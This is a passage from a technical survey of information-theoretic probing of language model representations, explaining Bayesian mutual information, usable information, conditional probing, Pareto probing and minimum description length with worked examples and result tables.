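| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
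| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

(The training words are those for the part-of-speech task; the columns from entropy to fastText also refer to that task.)

The part-of-speech tag of an English word has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's vector has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the vector contains at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. The best probe on fastText's vector has a cross-entropy of 0.39 bits, so that vector contains at least 3.22 bits. The estimated gain from context is 3.38 − 3.22 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tag's entropy.

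BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText for parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the word itself contains most of what is needed to tag it, so part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative task for probing. For dependency labels, BERT gave the higher estimate in every language. The gain was largest in English, at 12%, and was below 5% in five languages.

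Pimentel and colleagues report that in English BERT contains at most 12% more information than the fastText baseline, which makes the difference sound smaller than it is. The 12% is the gain of 0.55 bits as a share of the label's full entropy of 4.48 bits. Relative to the 3.48 bits that fastText provides, the gain is about 16%. More importantly, BERT cut the uncertainty that fastText left from 1.00 bits to 0.45 and raised the probe's accuracy from 78% to 91%. For English parts of speech, the gain was 4.4%, but accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, which halved the errors. A type-level embedding already removes most of the uncertainty about a tag, so even a large reduction in what remains is a small share of the total.

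### Why some gains are negative

Context cannot reduce the information in a vector, so the true gain is at least zero, but the estimated gain for Turkish parts of speech is −0.13 bits. The Turkish probe on BERT must therefore have been further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText, by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this error to the difficulty of learning the right functions from a limited number of examples. The size of the training set is not the whole explanation, because Marathi has the fewest training words of all the languages but a positive gain.

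Errors as large as those in Turkish could also occur where the gain looks plausible. A second control in the same study shows how large they can be in English. Pimentel and colleagues replaced fastText with a random vector for each word type, which the probe then adjusted during training. These vectors identify the word just as fastText does, so in theory both contain the same information about its tag. The probe's loss was 0.64 bits with these vectors and 0.39 with fastText. The 0.25-bit difference is entirely due to the probes, and it is larger than the 0.16 bits that separate fastText from BERT. One cause is that fastText has useful vectors for words absent from the probe's training data, while with the other embeddings the probe can only guess their tags.

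The English gain is therefore quite uncertain. By counting how often each word type has each tag, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that knowing only the word leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about its tag, though such counts tend to underestimate it. If the 0.26 figure is right, the true uncertainty is between 0.26 and 0.39 bits given fastText and between 0 and 0.23 bits given BERT, so the true gain could be anything from 0.03 to 0.39 bits.

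The negative gains suggest that Turkish parts of speech were harder for these probes to learn from multilingual BERT than from fastText, but they don't show how much information BERT encodes.

### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) try to define ease of extraction more rigorously in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They accept the theorem but point out that ordinary mutual information assumes a reader who already knows the true probabilities. Such a reader learns nothing from examples, can never be misled by a vector and never benefits from having the text processed first. Real probes differ in all three respects, so the paper defines information for a reader who is still learning.

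Their reader is a Bayesian agent. It has a set of possible models of the task and a prior, which states how probable each model is before any data arrive. After seeing a set $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples, it updates these probabilities and uses them to predict new tags. Its Bayesian entropy is

$$H_\theta(T \mid d_N) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p_\theta(t \mid d_N)$$

where $p$ is the true frequency of each tag and $p_\theta$ is the probability the agent gives it. Despite its name, this is a cross-entropy. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in this cost when the agent also receives the vector:

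$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

Bayesian mutual information can be negative, as a two-coin version of an example from Pimentel and Cotterell shows. The coins are fair and independent, so their mutual information is zero, but an agent that has seen no data wrongly expects them to match with probability 2/3. Before seeing the first coin, the agent gives each side of the second a probability of ½, so its log loss is 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, its loss is 0.585 bits when the coins match and 1.585 bits when they don't, each half the time. The average is 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. The agent's uncertainty, calculated from its own beliefs, falls by 0.08 bits even though its predictions get worse.

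The data-processing inequality no longer holds under this definition. A network can therefore increase the information in a sentence by processing it, meaning that an agent with the same examples predicts tags better from the vectors than from the words. For the same reason, BERT can provide less information than fastText. The figure of −0.13 bits for Turkish is legitimate as a comparison of what two agents have learned from the same data, though it is an error as an estimate of the gain.

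Bayesian mutual information depends on the number of examples, so Pimentel and Cotterell plot it as a curve. They choose priors that make the value zero before the first example. Under a weak condition on the agent's beliefs, the curve never rises above the true mutual information. It converges to that value as the number of examples grows without limit, provided that the true probabilities are among those the agent considers possible and some technical conditions hold. Otherwise it converges to usable information, which depends on the chosen probe family. The faster the curve rises, the easier the information is to extract. This approach limits how much the agent knows about the task rather than how complex the probe may be.

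Pimentel and Cotterell drew such curves for parts of speech and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. For each task they used 50 training sets, ranging in size from a single example to the whole collection. They compared BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT with fastText and random type-level embeddings. For English parts of speech, the random embeddings did much worse than fastText, but the gap slowly narrowed as the data grew, as expected for two representations with the same total information. ALBERT made the tags easiest to extract in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText.

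For English dependency labels, BERT and its relatives had negative values when there were few examples, while fastText was positive throughout. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, since with long vectors and a weak prior an agent can find patterns in a few examples that do not hold elsewhere. The curves for dependency labels were still rising at the end of the available data, whereas those for parts of speech had nearly levelled off in every language except Marathi. Part-of-speech tagging separated the representations when training data were scarce, although it had looked too easy to be worth probing.

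The experiments only approximate the theory's Bayesian agent, which averages over all the models it considers possible. That is impractical for a neural network, so Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable model, which amounts to training an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights. With the whole collection as training data, the result is essentially the lower bound from the 2020 study, and the new method adds the rest of the curve, for smaller training sets. The early part of the curve depends heavily on the prior, and a stronger prior might have prevented the negative values for BERT. The ranking of representations also depends on the number of examples. For English dependency labels, fastText was more informative than BERT with very little data, but BERT was ahead by 0.55 bits with the full training set of the earlier study.

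## What changes if information counts only when a limited reader can use it?

An encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, because it corresponds to exactly one plain text. Someone without the key still learns almost nothing from it. Mutual information is the same for both texts because it is defined without any limit on the reader's computing power, and a reader with unlimited power could break the code. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate a definition of information that includes the reader's limits. Under that definition, two layers of a network can differ in usable information even when neither has lost any information about the input sentence.

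### Predictive families

A predictive family $V$ is the set of functions a reader may use to turn an input into a probability for each label. In probing, it is the probe family, such as all linear classifiers. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader be able to ignore the input. If some function in the family can output a given set of probabilities, the family must also contain a function that outputs those same probabilities for every input. A linear classifier does this when its weights are zero and only its constant terms remain.

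The V-entropy of a label $Y$ given a representation $R$ is the lowest average loss that the family can reach or approach:

$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the correct label when it receives $R$. Without the representation, the reader has to give the same probabilities every time, and the lowest average loss is $H_V(Y)$. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

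$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R)$$

Usable information is never negative, because a reader who is free to ignore $R$ cannot do worse by receiving it. Its notation has an arrow because, unlike mutual information, it depends on direction. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a reader limited to fast algorithms, the input of such a function has far more usable information about the output than the output has about the input.

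If $V$ contains every function, the best one outputs the true probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information. If $V$ is restricted, usable information can reduce to a familiar statistic. Suppose the label is a number, and the reader must predict it with a bell curve of fixed width whose centre is a linear function of $R$. If the curve has variance ½ and the logarithm is natural, the loss is the squared distance from the centre to the label, plus a constant. Without $R$, the best guess is the mean, and its average squared error is the variance of the label. Usable information is therefore the variance minus the error of a linear regression, which equals the variance multiplied by the regression's $R^2$, the share of variance it explains.

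For a classifier with one constant per label, the loss without the input is the ordinary entropy $H(Y)$, so usable information cannot exceed mutual information. Enlarging the family of classifiers also cannot reduce usable information.

### A label that depends on two coordinates

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal chance and independent of the other. The label records whether they differ.

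| First coordinate | Second coordinate | Product | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | same |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | same |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | different |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | different |

The two labels are equally common, so the label's entropy is 1 bit. The coordinates determine the label, so the mutual information between them is also 1 bit.

A linear classifier computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and gives "different" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The two inputs labelled "same" have scores $b + (w_1 + w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 + w_2)$. The two labelled "different" have scores $b + (w_1 - w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 - w_2)$. Any weight that moves one score in the right direction therefore moves another equally far in the wrong direction. The loss is a convex function of the score, so the wrong move raises the loss more than the right move lowers it. The best weights are therefore zero, and the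 best constant is then also zero. The classifier gives each label a probability of ½, so its loss is 1 bit and the usable information is 0.

Accuracy can hide this. With $w_1 = w_2 = -1$ and $b = 1$, the classifier labels three of the four inputs correctly, but it gives the correct label for the fourth a probability of 0.05. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

If we add the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate, a linear classifier can put a large negative weight on the product and zero weight on the other two. As the negative weight grows in magnitude, the loss approaches 0, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the third coordinate can be computed from the first two and so adds no information about the input.

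A probe with a hidden layer does not need the third coordinate. If $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, two hidden units can compute $g(x_1 - x_2) + g(x_2 - x_1)$, which is 0 when the coordinates are the same and 2 when they differ. For that family of probes, the original two coordinates already have 1 bit of usable information. The amount of usable information therefore depends on both the representation and the family.

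Something similar happens in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and they reached 74% accuracy. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, linear probes reached 99%. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "theirs" and whose turn it is, just as the label in the table depends on both coordinates. A nonlinear probe predicted the colours with 89% accuracy.

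### How processing adds usable information

The data-processing inequality assumes a reader who can compute any function of $R$. A linear classifier cannot multiply two coordinates, so a network that multiplies them can make information usable that the classifier could not otherwise use. Decrypting a message does the same for a human reader.

The inequality still holds for processing that the reader could have done itself. For example, multiplying a vector by a matrix cannot make anything more usable for a linear classifier, because the classifier's own weights could include that step. If a linear probe does better on one layer than on the layer below, the improvement must come from the network's nonlinear steps or from the vectors of other words.

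Usable information can also fall from layer to layer. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measured usable information about the knowledge in the prompt at each layer of Llama models, and found that it was generally higher in the intermediate layers than in the last one.

The argument applies to text as well as vectors. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and some developers use a second model to monitor it. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), such a monitor can do better with the chain of thought than with the final output, even if a reader without limits could get more information from the output. Writing out the reasoning can turn faint cues into ones the monitor can use.

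### Estimating it from a sample

Usable information is also easier to estimate. With mutual information, a researcher cannot tell how much a better probe would raise the estimate. Xu and colleagues review the problems with special-purpose estimators. With one common kind, estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples compared at once, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. The variance of another kind grows at least exponentially with the mutual information.

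With a fixed family, the goal is to match the best function in the family, and more data bring the trained probe closer to it. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the log-probabilities always lie between $-B$ and $B$, the estimate from $N$ examples is within

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely functions in the family can match random noise on $N$ examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as much data halves the bound. Richer families can match noise more closely and need more data for the same guarantee.

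The guarantee assumes that training finds the function in the family that best fits the sample. This is reasonable for linear probes, because any local minimum of their training loss is also a global one, but less safe for large networks. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that when the family consists of language models, nothing ensures that training has found the best one, so researchers have to assume it has.

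### What a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a probe's score on type-level embeddings from its score on a network's contextual vectors. The result can be misleading when the two contain different information. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives the example of a sentence that uses *record* both as a noun and as a verb. A probe on type-level embeddings has to give both tokens the same part-of-speech tag, and it tags 75% of the sentence correctly. A hypothetical representation encodes a word's tag only when it is not the word's usual one, and is zero otherwise. A probe on this representation scores 25%, so the subtraction gives −50 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information the embeddings lack.

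Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. With $B$ for the baseline embedding and $R$ for the representation, it computes

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

where the brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end. Two vectors of 768 numbers become one of 1,536. In the second probe a vector of zeros takes the place of the representation. In Hewitt's example the joint probe scores 100%, and the difference is +25 points. If performance is the loss with its sign reversed, the result estimates conditional usable information:

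$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R)$$

For an unlimited reader, this gives the same result as simple subtraction whenever the representation determines the word. For a linear reader, the two methods can give different results, because it may not be able to recover the word from a deep layer.

Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test how deep in a network part-of-speech information remains accessible. Earlier experiments had found less of it in ELMo's second layer than in its first. This could mean that the second layer has less information about context, or only that words are harder to identify there. The team trained linear probes on English text for five properties, with ELMo's type-level layer as the baseline, and reported the results in bits.

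| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (English-specific tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the gap between the layers shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01. So most of what the second layer appeared to lose was information available from the word alone. For dependency labels, the gap narrowed but remained large.

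The smallest of these differences are uncertain. In theory, the conditional figure cannot be lower than the subtracted one, because a linear probe that also receives the baseline can ignore the baseline. But for sentiment in layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.01 bits lower, so errors of that size occur, and the remaining gaps for parts of speech are hardly larger.

The pattern was clearer in RoBERTa, which has 12 layers. Part-of-speech information declined in the later layers when measured by simple subtraction. Conditional probing showed that it lasted much deeper into the network and that only the part already available from the word declined. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

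Conditional probing can still mislead when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. To do this well, a network must estimate the studies' total precision, which depends partly on a hidden quantity, the variation in the true effect between studies. Garg measured how much the network's vectors improved a linear prediction of total precision over a baseline of the reported sampling errors. On data where sampling error mattered more, the gain in $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gain available to a linear reader from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The vectors provided about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop did not mean that the representation had become half as good.

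Garg also compared published results on Llama-2, whose vectors reportedly encode the coordinates of named places, with a baseline model that received only short letter sequences from the names. For places around the world, the baseline reached an $R^2$ of 0.61, and the published probes still did much better. For locations in New York City, it reached 0.33, while the probes had reached 0.22 on the smaller Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest. Clues in the names, such as borough names, could account for all of the probes' performance in New York.

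### Is the family arbitrary?

The main objection to usable information is that it depends on the researcher's choice of classifier family. A researcher can choose linear classifiers to report that the two coordinates contain no information about the label, or add a hidden layer to report 1 bit.

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of family to researchers, who should make it for reasons outside the theory. They treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. This works well for a claim such as "the network stores parts of speech linearly", where the family is part of the claim. It is less helpful to a researcher who has no such hypothesis and wants to know whether one network encodes more syntax than another.

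Another answer is to report results for many families. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues train probes of varying complexity and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy at each level of complexity. If one representation's curve is above another's everywhere, that representation is better whichever family is used. If the curves cross, which representation is better depends on how complex a probe the researcher allows. The area under the curve, or hypervolume, summarises it in one number, though Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting that number alone.

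This requires a measure of complexity. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which measures the matrix's overall size. For multilayer probes, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. They trained 100 linear probes and 50 multilayer probes for each combination of language, task and representation.

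On part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes on either type-level representation, fastText or one-hot vectors, were more accurate than probes on BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. The set-up may partly explain the result for one-hot vectors, because training adjusted the vectors along with the probe, but the complexity penalty covered only the probe's weights. This could not have helped fastText, whose vectors stayed fixed.

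Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy and turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word. The area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText in English, and 0.51 and 0.38 in Finnish. FastText was slightly ahead only in Marathi (0.27 to 0.25), which has very little training data.

To use the frontier, a researcher chooses a complexity measure instead of a family of probes. This is an improvement when several measures agree, as they often did here, but the area under the frontier still depends on the maximum complexity the researcher includes.

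### The network's own parts as probes

The network might supply a less arbitrary family of probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same form as a component of the network. Usable information then measures how much that component could extract from the vectors it receives. The final step of most networks is a linear map followed by a softmax, so the principle implies an ordinary linear probe for the last layer.

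They applied it to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head multiplies each word's vector by two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and scores every pair of words:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^{\top}(Q r_j)$$

A softmax turns the scores into weights. The attentional probe has the same form, but its matrices start from random values and are trained on sentences with known dependency trees. It gives each possible tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights on its edges. The family $V$ consists of one such probe for every choice of $K$ and $Q$.

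Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains on average 31.2 bits of information about its tree, enough to pick one tree out of about 2.5 billion equally likely ones. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from multilingual BERT (a reported 90% of the total), 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, and much less from an untrained transformer. Forcing $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, which makes the probe resemble some earlier probes for syntax, lowered the best result to 23 bits. The 31.2-bit total is an estimate from a deep network, and if it is too low, BERT's true share is below 90%.

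These figures show what an attention head could extract if someone trained it to find syntax trees. With the weights of BERT's actual heads, no head produced anything close to a syntax tree. The principle also doesn't specify which component the probe should copy. Copying an attention head, a feed-forward block (the part of each layer that transforms one word's vector at a time) or the output step can give different numbers for the same layer.

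*From Representation to Readout* (2026), a study of whether language models reveal which texts they were trained on, also keeps the component's trained weights. At each layer, it compares a newly trained linear probe with the model's own unembedding, the matrix that converts the final vector into scores for the next token. Where the probe does better, the layer contains linearly usable information that the unembedding would not yet express.

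### Why most current probes are linear

Most researchers still use linear probes, often with a short justification. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) argues that a nonlinear probe might solve the task by itself. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives a better reason, based on how transformers work. Apart from a normalisation step, a transformer's components read vectors through linear maps, and the next-token scores are a linear function of the final vector. Information in that vector can therefore affect the next token only if it is linearly accessible.

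This argument is good for the last layer but weaker for earlier layers. A feed-forward block applies a linear map and then a nonlinear function, so it can compute the product of two coordinates. A middle layer could therefore have no linearly usable information about a property that the next layer makes fully usable.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers a theorem in support of linear probes. If a linear map can read a feature from a network's vectors in every context, the part of the vector that encodes the feature lies in a fixed subspace. The theorem assumes linear readability, so it does not show that every feature a network computes is linearly readable. In a more informative experiment, the paper trains a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a classifier that has a hidden layer in place of the usual linear output step. The network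 reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. In some runs from other random starts, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. A linear output step seems to push a network towards linearly readable vectors, which it need not learn when the output step is nonlinear.

An easy precaution is to repeat the experiment with a second family of probes. In the study of viewpoint rotation, nonlinear probes raised the accuracy but did not change the conclusions about the models. The study of strategic play used linear probes to read an opponent's type from a model's vectors, and accuracy fell as the inference took more steps. Probes with two hidden layers showed the same decline.

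The largest component that could serve as a probe is the whole remaining network, which a researcher can use by asking the model, but this does not always extract more than a linear probe. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested how well language models predict which words a speaker will stress, using three levels of emphasis labelled from audiobook recordings. A linear probe on the contextual vectors of Qwen3.8 27B was right for 66.7% of words, and one on its type-level layer for 62.9%. Asking the model directly gave 58.6% with no examples and 62.0% with 500. Giving each word its most common label in the training data also gave 62.0%. Recalibrating the model's answers did not close the gap.

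The same study shows how much a stronger family of probes can change a comparison. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained recurrent probes, which process the vectors of a whole sentence and can compute the effects of context themselves. A recurrent probe scored 66.6% on random vectors that only identified each word, almost the same as the linear probe on Qwen's contextual vectors. Vectors from the best language model in the comparison raised the recurrent probe's score to only 68.0%.

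## How does description length measure the effort of reading out a property?

Usable information depends only on the best function in a probe family. Two sets of vectors can therefore have the same usable information even if a probe needs a few hundred labelled words to find the best function on one and a million on the other. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose a measure that separates such cases. The measure, called description length or codelength, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to convey the probe that the message relies on.

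### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Alice and Bob have the same vectors in the same order, but only Alice has the label of each one. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With the uniform code, she ignores the vectors and treats all $K$ possible labels as equally likely, so each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 5.5 bits for the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank.

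Now suppose that Alice and Bob share a trained probe. Both of them can build the same binary code from its probabilities, and the whole message then costs the probe's cross-entropy loss, added up over the dataset:

$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a vector and $y_i$ its label. Training a probe to lower its loss is therefore the same task as shortening the message.

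Bob does not have Alice's probe, so the code length must account for the probe as well as the labels. Otherwise Alice could train an enormous probe that memorises every label, and the labels would then take no bits to send. Sending Bob the probe's weights directly would take far too many bits. The main probe in Voita and Titov's experiments has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about two million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take up 66 million bits, while the uniform code for all 950,028 tags in the training data needs only 5.2 million. Voita and Titov use two methods that need fewer bits, the variational code and the online code.

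### The variational code

With the variational code, Alice sends each weight only as precisely as the labels require. She and Bob first agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over weights that they choose before training. Training then produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the others. The codelength is

$$L_{\mathrm{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

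The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels, averaged over weights $\theta$ drawn from $\beta$. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Describing the weight takes 2.3 bits if $\beta$ has the same mean and a standard deviation of ⅛, and no bits if $\beta$ is identical to the prior.

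The formula relies on the bits-back argument. Alice picks the weights at random from $\beta$, and she can use a useful string of bits as the source of randomness. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can work out $\beta$ and recover the string. Alice therefore subtracts the string's length from the probe's description length.

Training minimises the total bits needed to encode the probe's weights and the labels, so an extra weight stays in use only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to encode. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights of zero and lets training remove whole units from the probe. This gives them a codelength and a pruned probe whose size they can inspect.

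### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the form of the probe, its random starting values, the training procedure and how to divide the data into blocks. They then proceed as follows.

1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure from the same start, so they end up with identical probes.
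3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and Bob uses his copy to decode it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at positions $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, with $t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the codelength is

$$L_{\mathrm{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

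The table shows an invented example with 1,000 binary labels and two representations, A and B. Encoding the first block takes 1 bit per label because neither probe has learned anything yet.

| Labels | A, bits per label | A, total bits | B, bits per label | B, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
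| All | | 240 | | 370 |

After 400 labels the two probes predict equally well, so a researcher who compared only their final losses would find no difference. The message for B is 130 bits longer because that probe needed more labels to reach the same level. The codelength is the area under the learning curve, which plots a probe's loss against the number of labels it has trained on.

Voita and Titov also split the online codelength into two parts. Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 labels has a loss of 0.1 bits per label on them. Someone who already had that probe could encode the labels in 100 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remaining bits, 140 for A and 270 for B, as the bits needed to describe the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same subtraction to define how simple a model is, so that a simple model is one a learner finds quickly.

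Earlier researchers had varied the same two quantities by hand, with Zhang and Bowman giving their probes less training data and Hewitt and Liang shrinking the hidden layer until the scores on real and random baselines diverged. In a blog post about the method, Voita (2020) objects that a probe tuned to do badly on one control task may not be reasonable for other tasks. A codelength includes the effort in the score, so the researcher has less to tune.

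### Random tags on ELMo's type-level layer

Voita and Titov tested this on the part-of-speech control task, which gives every word type a random tag. On ELMo's type-level layer, their probe was right for 93.7% of the real tags and 96.3% of the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the layer encodes the random tags better than the real ones. But both codes were shorter for the real tags. The online code was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, and the variational code was 163 and 267.

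A word's identity determines its random tag but not its real one, so the vectors leave less uncertainty about the random tags. Voita and Titov's conclusion that accuracy is wrong here is therefore too strong. But a probe has to learn the random tag of each word separately, and the codelength includes the bits this takes.

The pruned probes show the difference in effort directly. Each started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and training removed the parts that took more bits to describe than they saved in encoding the labels.

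| ELMo layer | Tags | Inputs kept | Units in first hidden layer | Units in second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-level | Real | 406 | 33 | 49 |
| Type-level | Random | 427 | 214 | 137 |
| First contextual | Real | 664 | 55 | 35 |
| First contextual | Random | 824 | 272 | 260 |
| Second contextual | Real | 750 | 75 | 41 |
| Second contextual | Random | 815 | 308 | 481 |

On the type-level layer, the pruned probe for real tags had about 17,000 weights, and the one for random tags had about 127,000. Pruning hardly changed the accuracy of either.

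Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the type-level layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the ten probes, but the code was longer for them with all ten. The online code for the real tags took 163 to 173 kilobits, while the code for the random tags took 275 to 438, because small probes are less able to memorise words. The gap between the two codelengths therefore depends on probe size, so using it as a score would have the same problem as selectivity. Codelength was also steadier across five random seeds. It ranked ELMo's two contextual layers in the same order each time, while their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

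The agreement between the two codes was unexpected, because Blier and Ollivier had found in 2018 that, for image classifiers, variational codes were far longer than online ones. Voita and Titov suggest that this result may be due to the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) cites Blier and Ollivier's result and uses the online method to measure how well the words that an explanation marks as important can predict the model's answers.

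The variational and online codes agree better on rankings than on numbers of bits. For random tags on the type-level layer, the smallest probe had a variational code of 336 kilobits and an online code of 438 kilobits. On the same layer, Voita and Titov's smallest dataset, with 6,851 examples of relations between nouns, had a variational code of 11.5 kilobits and an online code of 15.9 kilobits. The online code is at a disadvantage on small datasets because its first probes then have only a handful of training examples.

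### Why the ranking can change with more labels

Learning the rule adds to the length of Alice's message only once, but the uncertainty that remains adds to it with every label. Learning therefore accounts for most of the codelength when the dataset is small, and the remaining uncertainty accounts for most of it when the dataset is large. The size of the dataset determines how much the codelength reflects effort and how much it reflects final quality.

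Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that this can reverse a ranking. In their theoretical example, each input is a string of $d$ random bits. The label records whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd or even, and the reader isn't given these positions. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a noisy copy of the label, wrong a fixed share of the time.

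Suppose the string has 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A reader who knows this error rate needs 0.469 bits per label with the noisy copy, however many labels there are. With the raw string, the reader can treat each example as an equation and solve for the hidden positions. A label takes 1 bit if its string is not a combination of earlier ones and no bits otherwise, so the total never exceeds 100 bits. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter description up to about 213 labels, and the raw string does beyond that. For 100 labels, the noisy copy takes 47 bits and the raw string almost 100, while for 1,000 labels the noisy copy takes 469 bits and the raw string 100.

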